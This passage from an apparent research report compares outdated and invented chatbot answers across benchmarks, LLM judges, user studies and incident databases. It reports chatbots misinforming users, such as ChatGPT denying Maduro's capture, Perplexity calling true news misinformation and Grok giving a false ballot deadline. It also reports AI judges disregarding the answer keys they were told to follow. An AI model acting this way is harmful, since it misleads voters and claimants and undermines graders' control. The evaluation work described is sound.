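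The table gives the drift scores. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of these | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

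The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is doubtful. If the answer key really was outdated on 64% of the time-sensitive questions, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the web answer on 78% of them, then at least 42% of the model's answers must have been current but marked wrong. The paper puts that share at 17%. The step that matched answers to each other probably made mistakes. Errors in the web answers will also have made some correct answers in the other four benchmarks' keys look outdated.

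Across eight models, the misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that outdated answer keys penalize newer models more. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the web answers, which may partly explain why its own answers matched them.

Outdated answer keys have a small effect on a model's overall score. They lower GPT-4o-mini's score by about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA and by less than half a point on TriviaQA. An evaluator who wants a single accuracy figure can almost ignore them, but they matter for measuring staleness because the affected questions are the ones that reveal it.

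Old test material can also push a model toward the old answer. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question. Qwen2.5 7B had an alignment gap of about +3 points without the passages and −12 with them. The model followed the old passages and scored higher for it.

### When a model does the marking

Many evaluators use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the chatbot's answers. The judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer and the one in the answer key, and checks whether the two answers agree. Because the judge has its own training cutoff, it may still grade some answers using outdated information after evaluators update the key.

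In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges follow an answer key that contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced right answers in the keys with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark by the altered keys. The judges only had to compare two answers, which requires no knowledge of the subject, but they often rejected answers that matched the altered key. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points.

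Random replacements can be absurd in ways that real changes usually aren't. Plausible replacements are closer to real changes, such as one coach succeeding another, and with them GPT-4o lost 8 points on questions from FreshQA, a benchmark of changing facts, compared with 33 for random replacements. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, perhaps because the judges had learned them less firmly. The riskiest case for a judge may therefore be a fact that stayed the same for decades and then changed. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its loss on FreshQA with random replacements from 33 points to 22.

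Judges can also work without a key, by checking whether the documents that an answer cites still apply. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on the numbered technical standards of the internet, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cites the old standard as current, plus three correct answers for comparison:

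- an answer that cites the new standard
- an answer that cites the old standard for a date when it still applied
- an answer that cites a different old standard, which a later one amended but did not replace

The comparisons expose judges that rely on shortcuts, such as rejecting every old document. A judge that did this would catch all the outdated citations but would also reject the second and third kinds of correct answer. The researchers counted a catch only if the judge said the document had been replaced and gave that as its reason.

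Each judge saw both standards' titles, dates and summaries. In some runs, it also saw a line from the replacement record giving the cited standard's status. When the record was complete, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a lookup in the same record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

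| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. Gemini caught 6 of the 24 and Gemma still caught none. The warning worked better for three of the judges, but it brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 standards that a later standard had only amended, not replaced. It had flagged the same number with no record and none with the unqualified record. The warning therefore seems to have made the judges disregard the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

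An evaluator with an imperfect record may do better to run the lookup and the judge separately, so that the judge still gives a verdict when the record has a gap. The judges had an easy task in one respect, because the researchers always gave them the newer standard. Someone checking an ordinary chatbot answer first has to find the newer document. Similar titles may also have helped the judges. The two titles were nearly identical in 33 of the 48 pairs, and Shah and colleagues suspect that judges treat such similarity as evidence that one standard replaced the other.

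### Tests built for change

FreshQA (2023) was an early attempt to keep a benchmark's answer key current. It has about 600 questions written by people, some with false premises, and its maintainers revise the answers by hand. It labels questions by whether their answers never change, change slowly or change fast. *OKBench* (2025), which presents a fully automated benchmark, lists the limits of several others. RealTime QA collects about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, so it depends on outside publishers and a weekly schedule. StreamingQA covers 14 years of news, but nobody has updated it since its publication. Daily Oracle generates new questions every day, but they test predictions rather than knowledge of past events.

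Newer benchmarks also replace the questions themselves. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) continually generates them from streams of edits to real-world data and checks that each answer is correct for its date. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) takes its questions from recent news. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on the latest version of FreshQA and 46.5% on SealQA-Hard, a harder set, but only 20.5% on *LiveNewsBench*. A high FreshQA score therefore does not show that a system can find new information, because the model may have learned most of the answers in training.

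These scores alone do not measure staleness, because a question about last week's event has no earlier correct answer for a model to repeat. A model can give an outdated answer to a question about who holds a post, but the evaluator can recognise it as outdated only if the maintainer keeps last year's answer key instead of overwriting it.

Evaluators need to recheck some entries in an answer key more often than others. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions labeled by how often the answer changes and whether that rate depends on circumstances. The name of a prime minister, for example, may need checking once a month in quiet times and every hour during a leadership crisis. Evaluators could use labels like these to decide which entries to recheck first.

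Another kind of test gives the model the evidence and checks only whether it picks the right version. The prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) supplies dated documents in no particular order, states the year the question is about, and warns that the documents will conflict. It then tells the model to choose the latest value that still holds. Scores on this test probably overstate performance in ordinary use, where nobody warns the model of a conflict.

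### Why tests for invention age slowly

Evaluators can test for fabrication by asking about things that do not exist. The *HalluLens* suite, for example, includes questions about made-up species, medicines and businesses, and the right response is to say that one doesn't know of them. Evaluators can also ask about obscure facts that never change, such as the birthday of a little-known person. The correct answers to both kinds of question will almost always be the same next year.

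An invented claim can later become true. As Churilov found, someone may register a software package name that a model invented. A false rumour that a minister has resigned may come true a month later. Evaluators should repeat the existence check before reusing an old test, but this is much less work than maintaining an answer key for facts that change.

This difference in upkeep is a reason to use separate tests. Anyone who wants a single general factuality test to last will tend to leave out questions whose answers change, so the test will measure fabrication but hardly measure staleness. TriviaQA already comes close to this, since only 2% of its questions are time-sensitive.

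### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, scores the two kinds of problem separately. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

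Factuality covers whether claims are accurate and free of hallucination. Timeliness covers whether the answer reflects current information and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. A chatbot that gives an old figure with a clear warning could fail the first part of the timeliness test and pass the second. The two categories also overlap, because an outdated figure is inaccurate. The scores therefore rate two qualities of an answer rather than counting two separate kinds of error.

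The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or an amount. Full Fact considers these errors serious where the facts affect people's rights or entitlements. Several models also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Such answers are neither outdated nor invented, so a scoring sheet with only those two categories would not cover them.

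A combined score would have hidden the contrast between the sensitive questions and the outdated figures. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of more than 3,000 answers, reports that a fifth had major accuracy problems, "such as hallucinated and/or outdated information". That figure does not show how many answers were outdated.

Daily questioning also shows how many days each chatbot takes to catch up if a figure changes during the ten weeks, whereas a single round of questions shows only whether the chatbot was right on that day. But seventy days of answers still cover only 22 questions, so the results describe those subjects better than they describe chatbots in general.

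### Provoking falsehoods and asking ordinary questions

Red-teamers often start with a falsehood and try to get a chatbot to repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tested 11 chatbots in January on ten provably false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a joint test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. That month, the charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published articles on them.

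These tests differ too much to show a trend, but none would find many staleness errors. The testers choose claims that were never true, so a chatbot has no earlier correct answer to repeat. A dramatic claim may also trigger a search or a cautious answer, while a question about the price of a train ticket contains no sign that the answer may have changed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election data also show different results for adversarial and ordinary prompts.

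To find outdated answers, a tester can list facts that have changed and write ordinary questions about them. Each entry needs the old value, the new value, the date of the change and an official source. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a test of this kind from July 2026. The test put 50 questions in German and English to 15 AI assistants with their default settings. Recent changes had altered the answers to 44 of the questions, which covered people in office, laws, prices, products and events. The other six were controls whose answers had not changed.

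The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all of them on the 44 changed facts. That is 16% of all 1,500 answers, the rate given in the article, or about 18% of the 1,320 answers that were not controls. Mistral's assistant gave the 2026 price of Germany's national rail pass as €49, which was the 2024 price, instead of €63. ChatGPT gave the correct tax rate for restaurant meals in German and an outdated one in English.

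None of the 195 answers to control questions, including some from a repeat run, reported a change that had not happened. One control was a deliberate trap about the German broadcasting fee. An official body had recommended raising it from €18.36 to €18.94, but the increase never became law, and all 15 assistants correctly gave the fee as €18.36. Tests need controls like this because an assistant that claimed everything had changed could otherwise look well informed.

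Six well-known facts are not enough to support the article's conclusion that assistants miss changes but do not invent them, because fabrication is more likely on obscure subjects. The 242 errors are also of mixed kinds. For example, Perplexity gave a German tax allowance of €12,816, which matches neither the 2025 nor the 2026 figure and may have been invented. The source is a marketing site and one person appears to have done the scoring, so the ranking of the assistants deserves less trust than the overall pattern.

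In that ranking, errors per 100 answers ranged from none for Claude to 52 for Microsoft's Copilot. The author attributes the differences to search, because assistants that visibly searched on every question stayed current. But Copilot visibly searched too, so searching alone cannot explain a good score. A tester should record both whether the assistant searched and which pages it used.

A red-teamer can make questions about changed facts harder by writing a request that depends on the change without mentioning it, as Phukan and colleagues did with their request for a foreword writer. Such a request is hard because it looks ordinary, whereas in a test for false claims the red-teamer applies pressure by insisting on the falsehood.

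Developers can use the same questions to check whether a fix works. In election testing that Anthropic described in 2024, Claude often failed to mention its training cutoff when its information might be out of date. The company added the cutoff date to the model's standing instructions, ran the test again and found that more answers mentioned it. This test measures whether users receive a warning, so a developer would need a second score for whether the answer is right.

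### One changed rule, four prompts

A tester can learn more from a changed rule by asking about it in several ways. One suitable rule is the weekly payment to asylum seekers in Britain whose accommodation includes meals. It rose from £8.86 to £9.95 in June 2025. According to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026), Stirling Council's website gave the outdated amount until the council corrected it. An evaluator who copied the answer key from that page would have marked the right answer wrong.

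The table shows four prompts based on this rule, with invented examples of each error.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Staleness error | Fabrication error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain:** How much do asylum seekers in catered accommodation get each week? | £9.95 | £8.86 | £14.20, which was never the rate |
| **Dated:** How much did they get each week in May 2025? | £8.86 | A rate that had ended before May 2025 | £14.20 |
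| **False premise:** Why did the government cut the payment in June 2025? | It raised the payment to £9.95 | "It did not change the payment, which is still £8.86" | An imaginary budget order that explains the cut |
| **Old document:** Here is a council page that gives £8.86. How much do they get now? | £9.95, with a note that the page is outdated | £8.86, with the page as its source | A Scottish top-up that appears neither on the page nor in any law |

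Testers compare the answers to the plain and dated prompts. If a model answers £8.86 to both, it has learned the old rate but missed the change. If it answers £9.95 to both, it has learned the new rate but wrongly applied it to the past, so testers need the dated history as well as today's rate.

The false-premise prompt can produce either error. An existence check catches the imaginary budget order but not the old rate. The tester should also run a version with a true premise ("Why did the government raise the payment?"), because a model that rejects every premise would otherwise pass.

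The old-document prompt tests how the model treats a source. If a model answers the plain prompt correctly but switches to £8.86 after reading the page, newer training data will not fix the error, because the model already had the right answer. If the prompt asks what rate the page gives, however, £8.86 is correct.

The tester should run all four prompts with search on and search off, each time in a new conversation. If the plain prompt fails only without search, search is correcting the model's memory. If it fails only with search, the system has probably found an old page. A model with a cutoff before June 2025 and no search cannot know the new rate, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether "£8.86, but this may have changed" counts as a pass. That answer is not a staleness error, because it does not present the old rate as current.

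Repeating each prompt several times may expose an invented amount if the answers vary, but matching answers aren't necessarily correct. The tester should also confirm the official rate on the day of the test and save the page, or the answer key will become outdated, like those in TriviaQA and SelfAware.

Testers should prefer rules whose new value has never applied before. Germany's reduced tax rate of 7% on restaurant meals, for example, ended in 2023 and returned in January 2026, so a model that has missed both changes still gives the right answer. To estimate an error rate, testers need to run the same four prompts on several dozen entries from the change list rather than on a single rule, and also on a set of rules that have not changed.

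## What users notice, whom the errors harm and what incident databases record

Unlike an evaluator, who knows when a rule changed and what it was before, a chatbot user usually has only the answer, perhaps a few links, and her own memory to go on. These clues can expose an invented answer, but they often seem to confirm an outdated one.

### What a user can go by

Other people's memories can seem to confirm an outdated name, just as a search did in the earlier example when it turned up the former chief executive's press releases. If a customer of the company asks a friend in the same trade, the friend may well remember a former chief executive but will not have heard of an invented one. If the friend does remember the name, the customer trusts the wrong answer more than she did before checking.

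People who already know about the change can recognize an outdated answer from memory. An employee of the company, for example, would notice the former chief executive's name at once. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so people who would notice the error are the least likely to ask the question.

Some made-up answers contain nothing whose existence a user can check. If a chatbot makes up a fee of £14.20 and gives no source, the user has to find the official fee to catch the error, and that search would also reveal an outdated fee. Checking whether something exists therefore helps users mainly when an answer contains a name, a title or a link.

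### How often people open the sources

Most people rarely open the sources of an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used 2025 browsing data from a panel of Google users. When a results page had an AI Overview (the summary Google places above its search results), 1% of visits led to a click on a source cited in it. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. The overviews may not have caused all of these differences, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question.

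People rarely click references even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and tracked their mouse movements, without mentioning the references to them. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. The sample is tiny, and the study used questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, whose answers hardly ever go out of date.

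Other figures are higher. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The Decoder describes a study in which, in 38% of sessions with an AI Overview, users opened a second source to check what they had read. In the same study, people scrolled further down overviews about health or finance than those about coupons, so they may check more when a mistake would harm them more.

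These figures are compatible with the 1% because they count different things. Someone who follows one link in a hundred answers can truthfully say that she clicks through, and someone who checks a second source may use one that the overview doesn't cite. People's reports of their own checking can also be unreliable. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers to learn how invented citations reach publication, and excluded three of 97 respondents because they agreed both that they often pasted references without checking and that they meticulously verified every field.

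Opening a source also helps less with an outdated answer, because an old page may support it. Ouyang and Narechania scored each chatbot's references from 1 to 4 for how up to date they were, and the averages ranged from 1.76 for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS to 3.39 for ChatGPT. A user of Hunyuan-TurboS would have to notice the page's age and look for a newer one to catch an outdated answer.

### Confidence labels and stated dates

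Developers could show users how confident a model is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* by showing 5,151 people right or wrong answers to questions about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

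The same researchers interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. One took 100% to mean that the answer matched its source exactly. Another thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Both readings are risky because an outdated answer can match its source and have a high confidence score.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In their own survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they check answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources rather than by using the chatbot's stated confidence.

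A date would be a more direct clue to staleness than a confidence score. But the experiment did not test a date as an indicator, so it cannot show whether a note such as "source last updated in 2019" would lead more people to check.

A chatbot's own statement of its cutoff date is unreliable. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) analyses a researcher's journal of learning with a chatbot that gave its cutoff as December 2022 when it was December 2023. Most of the information the chatbot supplied dated from 2019 to 2021, but some could only have come from 2023. The researcher relied on the stated date for much of the journal before noticing the discrepancy.

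A model's stated cutoff can also change from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 for its cutoff on 30 days. It gave January 2026 on 23 days, the end of August 2026 on six, and both on one. Its other answers also differed in length and judgement on those six days, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. A user could have noticed this only by asking the model about itself.

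None of these studies measured how well people spot outdated answers compared with invented ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested whether people could judge AI answers about research articles, but its researchers had a model write the wrong answers to be "plausible but incorrect", so none had gone out of date. Participants in *Sword and Shield* (2025) noticed "outdated or incorrect information" from a chatbot, but the study did not count the two separately. It is reasonable to expect that users miss outdated answers more often than invented ones, given the clues they have.

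In a simple, direct test, researchers could show all participants the same question about a changed rule and ask them to judge an answer to it. A third would see the current value, a third the old value and a third an invented one. Participants could search, and the researchers would compare how many in each group rejected the answer.

### A denied capture and a false deadline

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about the capture. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, examines their answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search tool, wrote that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims otherwise probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

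ChatGPT's denial was a staleness error, but Perplexity's suggestion that the reports were misinformation was never correct. A stale denial combined with such a suggestion can do more damage than an old fact alone, because it gives users a reason to distrust accurate news they have read.

The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had training data ending in September 2024, but when the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center therefore blames the failure to search, which it calls a product defect, rather than the old training data. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which could have led it to use fewer resources on the answer.

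Such denials can continue after the facts are settled. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* is a user's log of a conversation in which ChatGPT said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York City, although he had taken office at the start of 2026. ChatGPT withdrew the statement after the user, who already knew the answer, supplied more recent material. The correction depended on that knowledge, though a single log cannot show how common such cases are.

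Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, made a different kind of error during the 2024 US presidential election. After Joe Biden withdrew on 21 July, Grok told users that Kamala Harris had missed the deadline to appear on the ballot in nine states. A Reuters report in the AI Incident Database quotes a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, in which five states' chief election officials wrote that the deadline had not passed in any of the nine. Grok's answer concerned a recent event, but it was not outdated, because the claim had never been true.

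Fernando (2024) reported the letter on 6 August in *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok*. On 26 August, five weeks after Biden's withdrawal, Fernando reported that X had changed Grok. The 37 million people mentioned in the letter are the constituents the officials represent, not the people who saw the false answer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 760*, the false answer spread widely on social media.

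Other recorded inventions appear in formal documents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a revised white paper from South Africa's Department of Home Affairs that reportedly cited fictitious references, and a ruling by India's National Company Law Tribunal that reportedly relied on precedents made up by AI. The database dates the ruling to August 2024 but added the incident between May and July 2026, so an invention can go without an entry for almost two years even when it affects a legal decision.

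### How the harms compare

The table shows the usual pattern of harm from each error, judging by these cases and the ones in earlier sections.

| | Outdated answer | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People affected** | Those whose rights, duties or treatment have recently changed, such as voters, benefit claimants and patients | Those asking about obscure subjects, and anyone who receives a document that contains the answer |
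| **How many at once** | Potentially everyone who asks after the change, until the system catches up | Often one person or document, but sometimes many users of one chatbot |
| **When someone notices** | When an office rejects a form or payment, or never | When a reader looks for the source, or never if nobody looks |
| **Chance of repair** | Good for a wrong price, poor for a missed deadline | Good for a draft, poor once a decision or an attack has followed |

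The two columns differ more in when the harm starts and who can see it than in how serious it is. A rule change puts a new group of people at risk on a known date, and the authority that made the change knows roughly who they are. For example, a tax office that raises a threshold in April can test the main chatbots that week. There is no such date for an invented court case or birthday.

Outdated and invented answers can cause similarly severe harm, and the severity depends mostly on what the user does with the answer. A patient could be harmed by a withdrawn dose or by one that never appeared in any guideline. Installing malware registered under an invented package name, like the case Churilov found, can do damage that a corrected answer will not reverse.

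Professional checking also affects whom the errors harm. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up every case in a brief, and a judge can do the same. A claimant at home who asks a chatbot about her benefits has no opponent looking for mistakes. If her application fails, she may assume that she misunderstood the rule and never connect the refusal with the chatbot.

### Do outdated answers coincide more often?

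People who doubt an answer sometimes ask a second chatbot, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 30% of questions about facts that have changed. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions and exactly one is wrong on 42%, so the user often sees a disagreement. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 30% and the user never sees a disagreement.

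Different models seem likely to give the same outdated answers, because they learn from much the same old text, which usually favours one or two former answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) supports this with questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's local units. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old unit in 89% to 100% of their answers, even for changes they had learned in training. Many of these models could give the new units when a question named the reform.

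The other four models, including three of Anthropic's Claude models, gave only the old unit in 6% to 70% of answers. Two people who asked different chatbots from the larger group would usually get the same outdated unit and might take the agreement as confirmation. In an election audit, five of six models also gave the same outdated deadline.

However, different models can also invent the same thing. All five of Churilov's models named the same 104 non-existent packages. Outdated answers can also differ between systems. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT and Perplexity made a mistake about Maduro that Claude and Google did not. ChatGPT's answer changed within two days, so two of its users could have received opposite answers.

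Outdated answers are plausibly more likely than invented ones to coincide across systems when models answer from memory about facts with a long history. The claim is weaker for products that search, because their errors depend on whether each system runs a query and which page it finds. Those errors could still coincide if several systems found the same old page on an official site.

Researchers could test whether models share outdated answers more often than invented ones by asking the same set of models about recently changed facts and about obscure facts that never change. For each kind of question, they would count how often two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer. A high rate of shared outdated answers alone does not show that invented answers match less often.

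### How a report becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms involving AI. It depends on published material such as news articles, court orders and official notices. Its editors group all reports about one event under a single incident number. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide*, list five things a new incident needs:

1. a specific event
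2. an identifiable AI system
3. a causal role for that system
4. harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly caused harm
5. adequate evidence

To judge an AI system's causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They normally classify a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on as an "issue" or a product error, not an incident. Studies that report a pattern of errors without identifying individual events are also classified as issues. An audit could therefore find hundreds of outdated answers without adding any incidents to the database.

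Under the guide's special rule for legal work, an invented citation or quotation becomes an incident when it enters a consequential process, such as a court filing. A private draft that someone corrects before use normally does not qualify. The rule does not mention genuine cases that a later court has overruled, although a filing that relied on one could presumably qualify as a legal error.

Suppose a chatbot gives a voter last year's registration deadline and she registers too late. The case could meet all five conditions only if she saves the conversation, connects it to her rejected registration and tells someone who publishes the story. If the same chatbot misleads 500 voters, editors could record further cases as variants (separate events involving the same system, with similar causes and harms), but each would need its own evidence.

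*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difficulty. A popular chatbot can harm thousands of people even if it seldom errs, and some harms are visible only across a whole group. If 10,000 people received an outdated voting deadline and 50 of them missed the real one, turnout statistics would hardly change, and each of the 50 might think the mistake was their own.

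Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton counts 148 additions from May to July, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026 in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Editors also add old events, so this increase does not show that harm grew by a third. For example, the later batch includes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo that came from a deliberate search of local news.

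The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that listed about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards in September 2026. It draws on news articles and includes events that might lead to harm, so the two totals are not comparable.

### The nearest labels to "outdated"

The database also hosts systems for classifying incidents. The one most relevant to this question is GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures), in which an annotator records what the AI system was for, how it worked and what technical fault probably caused the harm. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives "concept drift" as an example of such a fault.

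In machine learning, concept drift means that the relation between a model's input and the correct output has changed since training. It is one cause of outdated answers, as when a chatbot names the chief executive who was in office at its cutoff but has since been replaced. The term fits less well when a model trained after the change repeats the old name, or when a search tool fetches an old page. It also covers faults that involve no outdated statement, such as a fraud detector that misses a new type of scam.

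The page lists the five most common faults in two groups, "known" (almost certain) and "potential" (probable). Concept drift is in neither list, so it can apply to at most 36 incidents as a known fault and 15 as a potential one, the lowest counts in the two lists. Chatbots are the known purpose in only 18 incidents, compared with 37 for autonomous driving, so the system has so far been applied to few cases of false answers.

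Annotators often have to guess an incident's cause. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023), 51% of the labels for the first 41 incidents classified were only "potential", because the reports seldom contained enough technical detail for certainty. Annotators could add a label for outdated answers without redesigning the system, since its set of labels is open.

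The second classification comes from researchers at MIT and sorts incidents by type of risk. None of the 23 subdomains on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page is specifically for outdated answers. Both errors fit subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", which has 105 incidents. Some cases may instead be among the 253 incidents under 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". Neither figure separates outdated claims from claims that were never true.

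### Why invented citations dominate the record

When a lawyer cites an invented case in a court filing, the opposing side looks for the case and tells the court that it does not exist. The judge may then issue a public order that names the lawyer and quotes the false citation. Charlotin's database of such decisions depends on these court records, and journalists can use them too.

The latest roundup puts 19 of the 148 new incidents in a group for legal, policy, journalism and other formal records. At least nine of the 19 concern court or tribunal cases, and at least ten have titles that mention faulty citations, quotations, references or precedents. No title from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592 mentions an outdated answer, although an incident with a title such as "AI-Generated Legal Errors" could involve one.

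Differences in reporting rates could reverse a comparison between the two kinds of error. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose chatbots cause 1,000 harmful staleness errors and 200 harmful fabrication errors in a year, and one in 1,000 of the staleness errors and one in five of the fabrication errors reach an incident database. The database would contain one staleness error and 40 fabrication errors, so fabrication would look 40 times as common when it was really a fifth as common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the observed ratio cannot be corrected by calculation alone.

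A well-documented incident shows that a type of harm has happened, and reports of it may show who noticed it and how long the repair took. Incident counts cannot show how often chatbots make either error, which error causes more harm or which chatbot is safer. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people use each system. They add that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably over-represented, and that a lack of recorded incidents in a sector does not show that none occurred.

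### A small recoding exercise

Researchers could count the staleness and fabrication errors already in the database. They could start with the 105 incidents under "False or misleading information" and add chatbot incidents from "Lack of capability or robustness". They would exclude incidents without a specific false claim, such as those about offensive language. Using a dated copy of the database would let others repeat the work.

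Two people would read the reports independently and give each false claim its own label, since one court filing can contain both kinds of error. For every claim, they would record when the AI system made it, then look up what the correct answer was on that date and earlier. They could use the following labels.

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staleness error | The claim was correct at an earlier date but not when the system made it | ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture |
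| Fabrication error | The claim was never correct and has no basis in any record | A non-existent case in a court filing |
| Other falsehood | The claim was never correct, but the system repeated it from an existing source | A rumour that a chatbot presents as fact |
| Cannot tell | The reports do not quote the claim or do not give enough information to date it | A news story that mentions only "AI errors" |

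Grok's claim about the ballot deadlines would test the instructions. The coders would first confirm that the deadlines had not passed, which would rule out a staleness error, and then look for an earlier post that made the same claim. If they found one that Grok had probably used, they would label the claim "other falsehood" instead of fabrication.

The coders could borrow the "known" and "potential" marks from GMF to show how sure they are. They should also record who discovered the error, such as a court, an official, a journalist or the user. If courts discovered most of the invented answers but almost none of the outdated ones, that would be evidence that legal paper trails produce much of the difference.

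Simple agreement between two coders can be misleading when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of claims on which the coders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 75% of claims as fabrications, 10% as staleness errors and 15% as other falsehoods. They would agree by chance on 0.75² + 0.10² + 0.15², or about 60%, of claims. If they agree on 88%, kappa is about 0.70, which is usually good enough for this kind of work. They would then discuss the remaining disagreements and publish their reasons.

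The exercise would take little time. Pittaras and McGregor needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they had to create new labels and three to five minutes when suitable labels existed. If two people each coded all 105 incidents at 30 minutes per incident, the work would take about 105 hours in total, though tracing the history of an obscure rule could take longer.

If a random sample of 100 false claims from a much larger set of incidents in the database contained no staleness errors, the coders could be 95% confident that such errors make up less than about 3% of the false claims in that set. They could not conclude the same about chatbot mistakes in general, because the sample leaves out every missed deadline that nobody reported.

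## Audits of election and news answers

Incident databases contain only reported errors, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Auditors can calculate one because they choose the questions beforehand and mark every answer. But most audits publish a single figure for all wrong answers.

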